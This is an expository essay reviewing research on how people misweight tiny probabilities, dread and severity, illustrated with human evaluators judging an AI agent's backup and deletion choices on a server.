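Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, warned that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". They tested 25 graduate students on probabilities from 1% to 99%, and described their formula for how people weight probabilities as a reasonably good fit between 5% and 95%. Later researchers have mostly used a similar range, and Imai and colleagues note that experiments rarely include extreme probabilities, for practical reasons. Applying such a formula at one in a million extends it to a probability 10,000 times smaller than the smallest one Tversky and Kahneman tested.

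The choice of formula matters enormously over that distance. Tversky and Kahneman used

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with a typical γ of 0.69 for losses. The two formulas nearly agree for ordinary probabilities and then separate.

| Stated chance | Weight from Prelec's formula (γ = 0.61) | Weight from Tversky and Kahneman's formula (γ = 0.69) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
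| 1 in 100 | 0.079 | 0.040 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.0084 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0070 | 0.000072 |

Tversky and Kahneman's formula shrinks the thousandfold difference between the last two rows to about 116-fold, compared with 5.5-fold under Prelec's. Suppose an evaluator weighs the risk of losing the database by one of these curves and otherwise chooses by expected utility. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, this person would insist on a backup until the risk fell below about 1 in 18 million. Under Prelec's, the threshold would be about 1 in 7 × 10²³, a probability too small for any real person to have an opinion about. Choices at everyday probabilities cannot show which formula is right.

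Both curves also conflict with the zero bids. Under either formula, the ratio of weight to probability grows without limit as the probability falls, so insurance looks like an ever better bargain. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009), in *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, show that people with such weights would fully insure against any sufficiently unlikely loss, even with fixed costs and a premium above the expected loss. They point out that real people ignore extremely unlikely events.

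Prelec's curve also mispredicts choices in the two-risk game. For a participant with 5,000 points, the riskier option's extra chance of ruin means an average loss of 7 points, which its larger gains exactly offset. Prelec's formula gives the riskier option's 15 in 10,000 chance of ruin a weight of 0.044 and the safer option's 1 in 10,000 chance a weight of 0.021, so the extra risk should feel like a loss of about 114 points. Almost everyone should therefore have chosen the safer option, but more than two-thirds chose the riskier one.

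A single curve cannot describe people who react to small probabilities in opposite ways. Johnson (2004), in *Rediscovering Risk*, writes that near zero and one "all bets are off", and that some individuals underweight small probabilities even though the average person overweights them. If some people bid nothing and others bid far too much, a curve fitted to all their bids would pass between the two groups and describe neither. Prelec's formula is useful for illustrating how an evaluator inflates small risks, but it is not a reliable way to convert an evaluator's choices back into true probabilities.

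### The three patterns on the server

In the server example, skipping the backup is right only when the chance of loss is below 1 in 100,000. Suppose the evaluator hears the correct figure, either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000.

| What the evaluator does with the figure | Choice at 1 in 1,000 | Choice at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds it to zero | Skips the backup and loses 99 units | Skips the backup, correctly |
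| Inflates it | Makes the backup, correctly | Makes the backup and loses 0.9 units |
| Notes only that a risk exists, and thinks backups are safe | Makes the backup, correctly | Makes the backup and loses 0.9 units |
| Notes only that a risk exists, and knows backups can fail | Skips the backup and loses 99 units | Skips the backup, correctly |

In the last row, the stated chances are the extra risk from skipping the backup. None of these evaluators changes their choice when the risk changes a thousandfold, so each is right in one column by luck.

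Rounding down does no harm if the evaluator's threshold happens to match the break-even probability. Someone who ignores every risk below 1 in 100,000 and takes every risk above it into account would choose correctly in both columns. But the break-even probability depends on the value of the data on the server. If the data were worth a hundred times as much, the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 10 million, and the same evaluator would approve a risk of 1 in 200,000 at an expected net loss of 49 units per deletion.

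Inflating a small probability is safer but still wasteful. An evaluator who follows Prelec's formula treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing the database as a loss of 700 units, when the true expected loss is 0.1. No plausible time saving on a routine job would persuade this evaluator to skip the backup, even though skipping it is the better choice.

An evaluator who notes only that a risk exists can err in either direction, depending on how the developer describes the alternative. Suppose skipping a backup loses data 15 times in 10,000 and making one still loses it once in 10,000, the same chances as in the two-risk game. If the developer doesn't mention that backups can fail, this evaluator will correctly choose the backup. If the developer gives the more complete description, the evaluator may decide that both options are risky and take the faster one, for an average net loss of 139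 units.

These errors do not cancel out when a developer pools many evaluators. If half of them round small risks to zero and the other half inflate them, the vote will be 50–50 whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. Ideal evaluators would split that way only at the break-even probability.

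## Probability neglect when the outcome is dreaded

Most of the experiments on small probabilities described so far used small sums of money, which few people dread losing. An agent can cause more frightening harms, such as wiping a hospital's patient records or the only photographs of a dead relative. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that strong emotion makes people concentrate on how bad such an outcome would be and give little attention to how likely it is.

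In Sunstein's account of probability neglect, large differences in probability often change what people do, but under strong emotion the change is far smaller than expected utility theory requires. This differs from overestimating a risk, which an accurate figure could correct, though Sunstein admits that the two errors are often hard to tell apart in practice.

### Electric shocks and arsenic

Sunstein finds the clearest evidence in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Participants imagined an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid it. Others imagined the same chance of losing $20. The median payment to avoid losing the $20 was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10. A 99-fold increase in risk raised the median payment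 18-fold for the money but only 1.4-fold for the shock.

Sunstein then tested a much rarer harm. He asked 83 University of Chicago law students the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. Each student read about a risk of either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. Some read only that the harm was cancer, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reports a repeat of the experiment at Harvard Law School.

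| Law school and description | Mean payment (median) at 1 in 1,000,000 | Mean payment (median) at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 ($25) | $194 ($100) |
| Chicago, vivid | $133 ($100) | $241 ($100) |
| Harvard, plain | $59 ($25) | $241 ($100) |
| Harvard, vivid | $211 ($200) | $250 ($100) |

The median payment at Chicago with the vivid description was $100 at both levels of risk, although one risk was ten times the other. The mean did rise with the risk, by 81%, compared with 173% for the plain description, but the difference between these increases was not statistically significant. The difference was larger at Harvard, where the mean rose by 18% with the vivid description and quadrupled with the plain one, but the groups whose sizes are legible in the results had only 13 to 19 people. Sunstein and Zeckhauser also give medians for Chicago that contradict Sunstein's original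 table and match the Harvard medians, which looks like a mistake.

The answer sheet at both schools may have produced part of the effect. Students ticked one of seven amounts, up to "$800 or more". A group with a median of $25 at the smaller risk could respond proportionally by ticking about $250 at the larger one, but a group with a median of $100 would have needed $1,000, which the scale did not distinguish from $800. The scale left less room for payments to rise with probability in the vivid groups, where they started higher, which is the pattern Sunstein predicted.

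### Bent probabilities or the least bad worst case

Rottenstreich and Hsee explain their result within prospect theory, proposing that people still multiply each outcome by a decision weight, but that emotion bends the weighting curve further, much as a lower γ does in Prelec's formula. People then react strongly when a risk rises from zero to a small probability, but weakly to further changes until the outcome is nearly certain.

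The other explanation is that people stop using probabilities. They may instead pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is called the minimax rule (the maximin rule stated in terms of losses).

Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, give an example in which minimax leads to a different choice than weighing outcomes by probability. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever, and another has a 10% chance of causing insomnia. A patient would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. The expected loss is 3 francs for the first drug and 2.50 for the second, so a patient who weighs outcomes by probability chooses the second. A patient who follows minimax chooses the first, because fever is less bad than insomnia, and would still choose it if the chance of insomnia fell to one in a million.

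A sufficiently bent curve is much harder to distinguish from minimax. Pachur and colleagues used this formula for the decision weight:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here γ measures sensitivity to probability, as before, and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. As γ approaches zero, p^γ and (1 − p)^γ both approach 1, so every probability strictly between 0 and 1 gets the same weight, δ/(δ + 1). When each option has only one possible harm, a person with such a curve always picks the smaller harm, as minimax does.

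However, the remedy depends on the explanation. Pachur and colleagues note that if emotion inflates small probabilities, it might help to draw less attention to them, but if people leave probabilities out of their decisions, it would help to draw more attention to them.

### Choosing between drugs and between losses

To compare frightening and ordinary outcomes fairly, Pachur and colleagues first asked participants how much extra they would pay for a drug without a given side effect, using twelve side effects that ranged from fatigue to memory loss. Participants then chose between pairs of drugs that each had some chance of a side effect, and between pairs of gambles that replaced each side effect with the price they had given for avoiding it. Someone who weighed outcomes by probability, and whose prices were accurate, would choose the same way in both versions.

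In the first experiment, 40 students reversed their choice between the two versions 46% of the time. Random answers would also cause reversals, but most of these went in the same direction. In 86% of the reversals where the two rules disagreed, the participant followed expected value for money and minimax for drugs. Pachur and colleagues call this difference the affect gap. They found a similar gap for pleasant outcomes, when 80 students chose between chances of winning hotel extras such as a sea view.

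Fitting each rule to each person's choices gave clearer results. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, later repeated this with 82 people and 44 choices of each kind. They replaced expected value with prospect theory, which gave the weighing rule a better chance of matching people's choices because its curve could be fitted to each person.

| Experiment | Type of choice | Weighs outcomes by probability | Follows minimax | Fits neither |
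|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachur and colleagues, 40 people | Money | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| Pachur and colleagues, 40 people | Side effects | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Pachur and colleagues, 96 people | Money | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| Pachur and colleagues, 96 people | Side effects | 20% | 76% | 4% |
| Suter and colleagues, 42 people who saw no prices beside the side effects | Money | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Suter and colleagues, 42 people who saw no prices beside the side effects | Side effects | 29% | 31% | 40% |

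The 76% for minimax probably overstates how many people ignored probabilities, because the only other model in that comparison was exact calculation of expected value. When Suter and colleagues allowed for distorted probability weights, minimax described fewer than a third of people, about as many as prospect theory did. For another 40%, neither model did better than chance after adjusting for model flexibility. Some people seem to ignore probabilities when the outcome is unpleasant, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that most do.

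Pachur and colleagues fitted a curve to the combined choices of the 96 students, and for side effects it was almost completely flat. Their formula gave a 0.5% chance and a 99% chance the same weight, about 0.84. For money, the weights were about 0.04 and 0.94. The flat curve and minimax fitted the side-effect choices about equally well, as one would expect from the formula.

The 96 students also had to click on boxes to see each outcome and probability, which let the computer record what they looked at. For money, they opened outcomes and probabilities equally often, about 5.5 times each per choice. For side effects, they opened outcomes 4.5 times and probabilities 4.0 times per choice, a statistically reliable but small difference. Even for side effects, 47% of the clicks were on probabilities, so if these students neglected probability, they mostly did so after seeing it.

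Philips, Pachur and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, tested whether emotion uses up the mental capacity people need to weigh probabilities. They told about half of their 153 students to choose as fast as possible and the rest to take their time. When the choices involved side effects, about 61% of each group avoided the outcome they had rated more upsetting. When the choices involved money, 81% of the hurried group and 89% of the other followed expected value. If a lack of mental capacity caused this difference between emotional and monetary choices (the affect gap), hurrying should have widened it, but it did not. Philips and colleagues suggest that people may instead be trying to avoid regret, though they call this speculative. The result makes it doubtful that evaluators would weigh probabilities better if a developer gave them more time.

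### Weaknesses in the evidence

FORRT's replication atlas lists only one attempt to replicate Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, by Klein and colleagues (2018), and records it as a failure. The attempt repeated a different experiment from the shock one. In the original, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When both prizes were certain, 35% chose the kiss, but 70% did when each had a 1% chance. Among 7,218 people in the replication, the figures were 51% and 47%, a slight difference in the opposite direction. The failure weakens the general theory that emotion bends the probability-weighting curve, but the replication did not test the shock result.

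Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007), in *A shocking experiment*, came closer to testing it by giving 37 people real shocks to the foot. Participants made 60 choices, such as between a 1-in-6 chance of a strong shock and a 1-in-3 chance of a milder one. Berns and colleagues fitted Tversky and Kahneman's formula and found a median γ of 0.685, almost the same as the 0.69 for imaginary losses of money, so the real shocks did not appear to bend the curve further.

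This result appears to conflict with Rottenstreich and Hsee's finding, but the experiment differed from theirs in ways that could matter. Its smallest probability of a shock was 1 in 6, far above the 1% chance that people in their study had offered $7 to avoid. Participants had also been through 120 rounds of possible shocks before making any choices, and familiarity may have reduced their dread.

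The shock and arsenic studies also compared separate groups, which is a concern because a student who sees only "1 in 100,000" has nothing to compare it with and may offer the same amount for any number that sounds small. Sunstein cites an insurance study led by Howard Kunreuther in which nobody tried to frighten the participants, yet separate groups offered the same average premium at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000.

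Many people still neglect probability when they see several risks together. In a survey by Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues, also cited by Sunstein, more than 40% of people would pay the same amount for very different reductions in the risk of death. The drug experiments avoid the weakness of showing risks separately, since participants could see both options and both probabilities for every choice.

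These results depend on the prices that people put on side effects. Suppose someone names 100 francs for memory loss and 10 for fatigue but really considers memory loss 50 times as bad. This person could weigh probabilities perfectly and still accept a 50% chance of fatigue to avoid a 2% chance of memory loss. At the stated prices, they would be accepting an expected loss of 5 francs to avoid one of 2, so the choice looks like minimax. Suter and colleagues' version of prospect theory doesn't solve this, because it could shrink the differences between stated prices but not stretch them.

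Another objection is that a side effect described in words is harder to multiply by a probability than a sum of money. Suter and colleagues tested this by showing half of their participants the price they had put on each side effect next to its name, and it made no reliable difference. Within each type of outcome, choices were also less sensitive to probability when the outcomes were more upsetting, which suggests that the gap isn't just due to the difference between words and numbers. For money, though, the more upsetting losses were also much larger, with a median of 200 francs against 15 for the less upsetting ones.

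Nearly all of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices. Participants in the drug experiments didn't take any drugs, and those in the arsenic study didn't pay for cleaner water. Sunstein expects real markets to reduce probability neglect, because some buyers will notice the difference between two risks and move prices. An evaluator is closer to a survey respondent than to a buyer, since a wrong answer normally has no consequences for the evaluator.

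### Is dread an error?

Some scholars of risk deny that ordinary people misjudge dangers that experts consider minor. They credit the public with a "rival rationality", in which people consider factors besides the number of deaths, such as whether a risk is voluntary, controllable, fairly distributed or especially dreaded. Sunstein sees some truth in this, but thinks that probability neglect explains much of the disagreement between experts and the public.

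The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate severity from probability. An evaluator who values a family's photographs at ten million units instead of 100,000 has made no mistake about risk, and a developer should not correct that figure. A painful death may also be worse than a quick one, so students could reasonably pay more to avoid the gruesome cancer. But under expected utility, a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of any harm is a tenth as bad as a 1-in-100,000 chance of the same harm. If someone would pay the same to avoid either risk, the severity they assign to the harm cannot easily explain it, though it can explain why they would pay a lot in both cases.

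Fear complicates this, because it is unpleasant in itself and may not depend on the odds. Sunstein describes experiments in which people waited for a possible shock. Its strength affected their bodily reactions, but its probability did not. Suppose that waiting in fear is as bad as losing f dollars and the shock itself is as bad as losing s dollars. The median payments in Rottenstreich and Hsee's study then give two equations:

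f + 0.01s = 7 and f + 0.99s = 10

The solution is about $6.97 for the fear and $3.06 for the shock. Someone with those values could offer $7 and $10 without neglecting probability. The split is only an illustration because the medians come from different groups. Still, it shows that nearly flat payments don't prove an error.

This defence is weaker for an agent's actions. Unlike the person waiting for the shock, a user who never learns that the agent took a one-in-a-million risk feels no fear. A user who does know may worry all the time, but that worry comes from having the agent on the server and hardly changes from one deletion to the next. The evaluator's unease while reading about the deletion does not harm the user.

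Focusing on the worst case can also be sensible when nobody knows the probability, as Sunstein acknowledges. An evaluator who sees only a deletion command, and can't tell what it might destroy, has good reason to prefer a backup. That reason no longer applies once a reliable probability is available. A developer should therefore respect evaluators' judgments of how bad a harm is, but treat it as a probable mistake if they respond identically to a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of that harm.

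### How vivid descriptions change comparisons

If evaluators respond weakly to probability and strongly to wording, the description of a harm can matter as much as its probability. At Harvard, describing the cancer vividly raised the average payment for removing a one-in-a-million risk from $59 to $211. With the plain description, making the risk ten times larger raised it to $241. Across the whole Chicago sample, the vivid wording had about half the effect of a tenfold increase in risk, and the effect of the wording was not statistically significant.

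Who is responsible for a harm can have a much larger effect. Sunstein cites research by Peter Sandman and colleagues comparing radiation from nuclear waste, which makes people angry, with radon, a naturally occurring gas that seeps into houses. Anger affected people's sense of threat about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. Data loss caused by a company's AI agent could plausibly provoke more anger than the same loss from a failed disk, although none of these studies tested that.

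Suppose an agent can tidy a server in two equally fast ways. Method X has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a family's only photographs, a loss of 100,000 units. Method Y has a 1-in-100 chance of ruining accounts that would take a month to rebuild, a loss of 1,000 units. The expected loss is 0.1 units for X and 10 units for Y. An evaluator who follows minimax compares only the worst outcomes, and so chooses Y. Over a million clean-ups, that choice would on average save one family's photographs and ruin 10,000 sets of accounts.

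The same evaluator may switch to X if the developer describes the photographs as "some image files" and the accounts as "a month of somebody's work", although neither the harms nor their probabilities have changed. Naming one cause of a harm can also make it seem worse. In a study Sunstein cites, people offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against all causes, including terrorism.

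Evaluators might feel less dread than the people in these experiments, since the files belong to someone else. But the affect gap has also appeared when people choose for others, according to a 2019 paper by Popovic, Pachur and Gaissmaier that Philips and colleagues cite. A contractor who reads hundreds of deletion commands a day may still react emotionally only to the few with a distressing description.

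## Compressed judgments at the ends of a scale

Dread is one reason people treat very different risks alike, but they make similar mistakes about things nobody fears, such as the number of dots on a screen. One explanation is that the mind holds only a rough estimate of a quantity and pulls it towards a typical value, so estimates of extreme values end up too close together. This compression can affect an evaluator's judgment of how likely a harm is, how bad it is, or how much approval an action deserves. A rating scale with a fixed top and bottom can then compress the judgment further.

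### Rough estimates and typical values

Suppose a screen usually shows about 50 dots, and at a glance it now seems to show 200. The glance is unreliable, and an unusually high impression is more likely to be too high than too low, so a sensible guess is somewhat below 200. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) reviews experiments in which people do roughly this. They underestimate large numbers of dots and overestimate small numbers above about five, and a distracting second task makes this bias stronger.

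The best weight to put on the impression is

β = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

where σ² measures how much the true values vary and ν² measures how noisy the impression is. Without noise, β is 1 and the person can rely on the impression alone. If the noise is as large as the variation, β is 0.5 and the best estimate lies halfway between the impression and the typical value. Khaw and colleagues measure these distances on a logarithmic scale, where going from 10 to 20 is as big a step as going from 100 to 200.

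For probabilities, the corresponding scale is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). An even chance has log-odds of 0, a chance of 1 in 1,000 has −6.9, and a chance of one in a million has −13.8. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) lists a formula by Zhang and Maloney (2012) among the classic descriptions of how people distort probabilities. It makes the perceived log-odds a straight-line function of the true log-odds:

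ln(q/(1 − q)) = γ × ln(p/(1 − p)) + (1 − γ) × ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))

Here p is the true probability, q is the perceived one, and p₀ is the value towards which people pull their estimates. The weight γ plays the same role as β. If p₀ is 50%, the last term is zero, and a γ of 0.5 halves the log-odds.

| True chance | True log-odds | Perceived log-odds | Perceived chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
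| 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −2.3 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 | −3.5 | 1 in 33 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.8 | −6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |

With these illustrative values, a thousandfold difference in risk shrinks to about 31-fold, and a one-in-a-million risk feels like 1 in 1,000.

People compress the ratios between probabilities near the ends of the scale, even though they are often better at noticing small differences in percentage points there. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* notes that they find the difference between 0.99 and 1 larger than the difference between 0.50 and 0.51. In the formula, a percentage point also matters more near the ends, since going from 50% to 51% raises the log-odds by 0.04 and going from 98% to 99% raises them by 0.70. But expected loss depends on the ratio between probabilities. Chances of 1 in 1,000 and one in a million differ by only about a tenth of a percentage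 point, yet the expected loss from the same outcome is 1,000 times as large at the higher probability.

Compression at very small probabilities may be worse than a straight line suggests. *The bounded rationality of probability distortion* (Zhang, Ren and Maloney, 2020) adds the assumption that the mind can represent only a limited range of probabilities, so any beyond the end of that range would look alike. People would need a very wide range, because the frequencies of different causes of death span six orders of magnitude, as *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* points out. The same paper explains that when perception adapts to its surroundings, one stimulus can seem ten times as large as another in one setting and only twice as large in a different one. This does no harm if a person only needs to know which is larger, but an evaluator weighing a risk against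 ten minutes of work needs to know how large the risk is.

### Noise or a taste for caution

Evaluators give small risks extra weight. A developer has more reason to correct this if it comes from noisy estimates than if it reflects a real preference. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) tried to tell the two causes apart by asking people how sure they were of their own decisions.

In the main gambling experiment, 500 people recruited online said how much lotteries were worth to them. Each lottery paid between $15 and $25 with a stated probability from 1% to 99%, and otherwise nothing. Participants then gave the chance that their true valuation lay within 50 cents of the amount they had named. They expressed some doubt in 83% of cases.

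People who felt unsure responded much less to probability. Each extra dollar of expected value raised people's valuations by about 73 cents on average when they reported no doubt, and by about 40 cents when they reported 50% doubt. Unsure participants valued unlikely prizes more highly than confident ones did, and likely prizes less. In an earlier experiment that included losses, unsure people were also more averse to unlikely losses and more willing to gamble when losses were likely. A pull towards a middle value can explain all four tendencies, while a general liking or dislike of risk can't easily do so.

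The correlation alone doesn't show that noise causes compression, so Enke and Graeber also made the same problems harder. Some participants saw a 10% chance written as (7 × 6)/2 − 11 percent. Reported doubt rose by 45%, and valuations moved closer to the middle. The earlier experiment replaced some fixed probabilities with a random draw from within five percentage points either side. This doesn't change expected utility, but it had a similar effect. If compression came only from a fixed taste for caution, writing a probability as an arithmetic puzzle would not increase it. However, even participants who reported no doubt responded less than fully to expected value on average, so a taste for caution may still explain part of the result.

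This evidence supports the general idea of a pull towards the middle but says little about one in a million. The smallest stated probability was 1%, and people felt surer of their answers near either end of the range. Enke and Graeber also describe the pull on an ordinary scale instead of a log-odds scale:

average valuation = λ × best valuation + (1 − λ) × middle value

The estimated middle value for lotteries is about 40% of the prize. Suppose λ is 0.9, so people rely mostly on their own calculation. They then value a 1-in-1,000 chance of a prize at 4.09% of the prize, and a one-in-a-million chance at 4.00%. The thousandfold difference almost disappears, whereas the log-odds formula left a 31-fold difference even with a much stronger pull. The same averages would appear if people calculated correctly 90% of the time and answered at random otherwise. As with the probability-weighting formulas,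 we can't tell from results at ordinary probabilities whether the ordinary or the log-odds scale is right near zero.

### How noise can look like risk aversion

Khaw and colleagues tested the noisy account on amounts of money. Each of 20 Columbia University students made several hundred choices between a certain payment and a 58% chance of a larger one. The certain payments ranged from $5.55 to $31.40. The researchers avoided round numbers so that the students would judge by feel instead of calculating.

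In their model, the student has a noisy sense of both amounts and pulls each towards a typical amount, which shrinks the ratio between them. With a β of 0.9, for example, a prize twice as large as the certain payment seems only 1.87 times as large. A fair bet therefore looks slightly unfair, and the student turns it down more often than not, even though they don't dislike risk. The model also implies that only the ratio of the two amounts matters, so multiplying both by the same number should leave the choices unchanged.

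The results came close to this prediction, except that choices were somewhat less sensitive to the size of the prize when the certain payment was $31.40. For 19 of the 20 students, the evidence favoured a single pattern based on the ratio over a separate pattern for each certain payment. The model also fitted the choices better than standard models in which people know the amounts exactly, value each extra dollar less than the one before, and make random errors in the final choice. Students whose choices were more erratic tended to be more averse to risk, as one would expect if noise caused both.

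The probability was always 58%, so the experiment can't show how people perceive small probabilities. Khaw, Li and Woodford varied the probability in a follow-up, *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, and asked people how much they would pay for each lottery. They attribute every departure from expected value in these bids to the way people adapt to their own cognitive noise.

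For losses, the model predicts the opposite behaviour. When someone has to choose between a small certain loss and a chance of a larger one, the larger loss seems smaller than it is, so gambling looks more attractive. An evaluator on the server faces this choice, because the alternative to spending ten minutes on a backup is to risk losing the database. Compressing the size of the loss favours skipping the backup, but compressing the probability has the opposite effect because it makes a small chance seem larger.

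### When a larger harm barely feels worse

People also respond less and less to each additional victim of a disaster. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. Someone who cared only about the number of lives would have given the same answer both times.

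Suppose that the felt badness of a disaster is the number of deaths raised to some power b. This compression would produce these answers if b were about 0.24, because reducing the deaths from 15,000 to 6,000 would then feel as valuable as reducing them from 290,000 to 190,000. A disaster that kills 10,000 times as many people would feel only about nine times as bad.

This is one possible reading of the medians, but people may also have considered the share of those at risk whom the institute would save, which was 60% in the smaller group and 34% in the larger. Either way, the judgment is hard to defend, because it makes saving a life less valuable when more strangers are in danger. People can be similarly insensitive to amounts of money. In Perfors and Van Dam's game, people with 7,000 points to lose chose much like those with 3,000.

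In the server example, compressing severity can distort a judgment more than compressing probability. The true loss is 100,000 times the gain from skipping the backup. The table below uses γ = 0.5 for probability and b = 0.24 for severity, although nobody has shown that these values apply to lost data.

| What the evaluator compresses | Highest risk at which they would skip the backup |
|---|---|
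| Neither | 1 in 100,000 |
| Probability only | 1 in 10 billion |
| Severity only | 1 in 16 |
| Both | 1 in 220 |

The two errors partly offset each other, but an evaluator who makes both would still accept a risk about 450 times too high. If b were also 0.5, the errors would cancel almost exactly, and the evaluator would switch at about 1 in 100,000. In that case, a developer who corrected only the evaluator's sense of probability would make the evaluator's choices worse.

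### Ratings from 0 to 10

A short rating scale can't represent large differences, although a developer might ask for ratings to avoid saturation because they could in principle show how much better one option is. Suppose one harm is 10,000 times as bad as another, and an evaluator rates the worse one 10 out of 10 for severity. A proportional rating for the milder harm would be 0.001, which rounds to 0, the score for no harm.

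To record the milder harm as a harm, an evaluator has to rate it at least 1. If the developer treats the ratings as amounts, the worse harm counts as at most ten times as bad, or seven times on a scale from 1 to 7. An agent trained to minimise total severity would therefore cause the worse harm once to prevent the milder one eleven times, even though the worse harm is actually 10,000 times as bad.

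Evaluators could instead treat each point as a tenfold increase, so that the milder harm scores 4 and the worse one 8. This preserves how much worse one harm is than the other if everyone follows the same rule and the developer converts the scores back before averaging them. If the developer averages the raw scores, the worse harm counts as only twice as bad.

Approval ratings have the same problem at the top of the scale. Suppose 10 means a tidy server and 0 means a wiped database, and an ideal evaluator rates each command by its average result. Deleting without a backup scores 9.99 if the risk of wiping the database is one in 1,000, and 9.99999 if it is one in a million. Rounded to whole numbers, both score 10. Even if evaluators could give decimals, ratings that typically varied by a point would hide the difference. The developer would need about 80,000 ratings of each command to detect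 it at two standard errors.

Research on forecasting suggests that coarse scales discard information people have. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasts of world events become less accurate when forecasters have to use words or too few categories, and that the most accurate forecasters lose the most accuracy. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that precision helped especially with very rare events, such as mass atrocities. These were forecasts of probability, so the findings don't show how well people could rate severity on a finer scale.

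### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

An evaluator who thinks in whole percentages has to report any risk below 1% as either 0% or 1%. Entering 1% for a one-in-a-million chance of losing the database gives an expected loss of 1,000 units instead of 0.1.

A survey connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how much the answer can depend on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022 to collect estimates of the risk of global disasters. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions.

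The institute also asked several hundred members of the public. Ezra Karger, its research director, told 80,000 Hours that their median estimate was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The researchers then asked the same people again, this time giving them eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities. The median for any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

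The second version of the question changed two things, as readers noted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It asked for odds of the form "1 in x", and it showed rare events for comparison. Either change could have lowered the estimates, so the result doesn't establish that people think more clearly about odds than about percentages. People usually see odds in connection with lotteries and other unlikely events, so the format alone may suggest a small number. A list of very rare events may also lower estimates in any format.

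Separating the two effects requires the combinations missing from this pair of questions. One reader proposed giving rare examples as percentages, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and common examples as odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

| Format | Without rare examples | With rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | Median of 5% | Proposed |
| Odds | Proposed | Median of 1 in 15 million |

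If percentages with rare examples also produced estimates in the millionths, the examples would be enough to explain the drop. If odds with common examples produced estimates that low, the odds format would be enough to explain it.

A follow-up gives some reason to think the examples influenced people's answers. Karger said that when the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. These people may have been using the bottom of the list to say "very unlikely", much as others use 1%. Karger wasn't sure whether their answers were bad estimates or attempts to say that the risk was very low.

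Neither median is therefore a good measure of what the public believes about extinction. The survey also can't show which is more accurate, because the true risk is unknown. The institute had not repeated the test with experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in those groups, because the experts had mostly formed views beforehand and the superforecasters were more used to probabilities.

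### Testing estimates against known risks

Researchers can check estimates of rare events when they already know the answer. Karger demonstrated this by asking the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's figure of about 1 in 50,000. Reference events therefore don't always lower people's estimates. But this is only one case, and Karger said that nobody yet knew whether giving people reference events helps on average.

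In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) proposed checking whether skilled forecasters' judgments of tiny probabilities are consistent with one another, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. They also planned to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning, instead of asking for a number.

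One question in the plans is whether forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. On the server, a ten-minute backup exactly breaks even at a probability of 0.001%, but at 0.000001% it wastes nearly all of that time. Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't distinguish the two, society should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the plans, replied that people probably say 0.001% when they mean something smaller more often than they make the opposite mistake, because they rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001%. If so, the precautionary rule would inflate estimates that are already too high.

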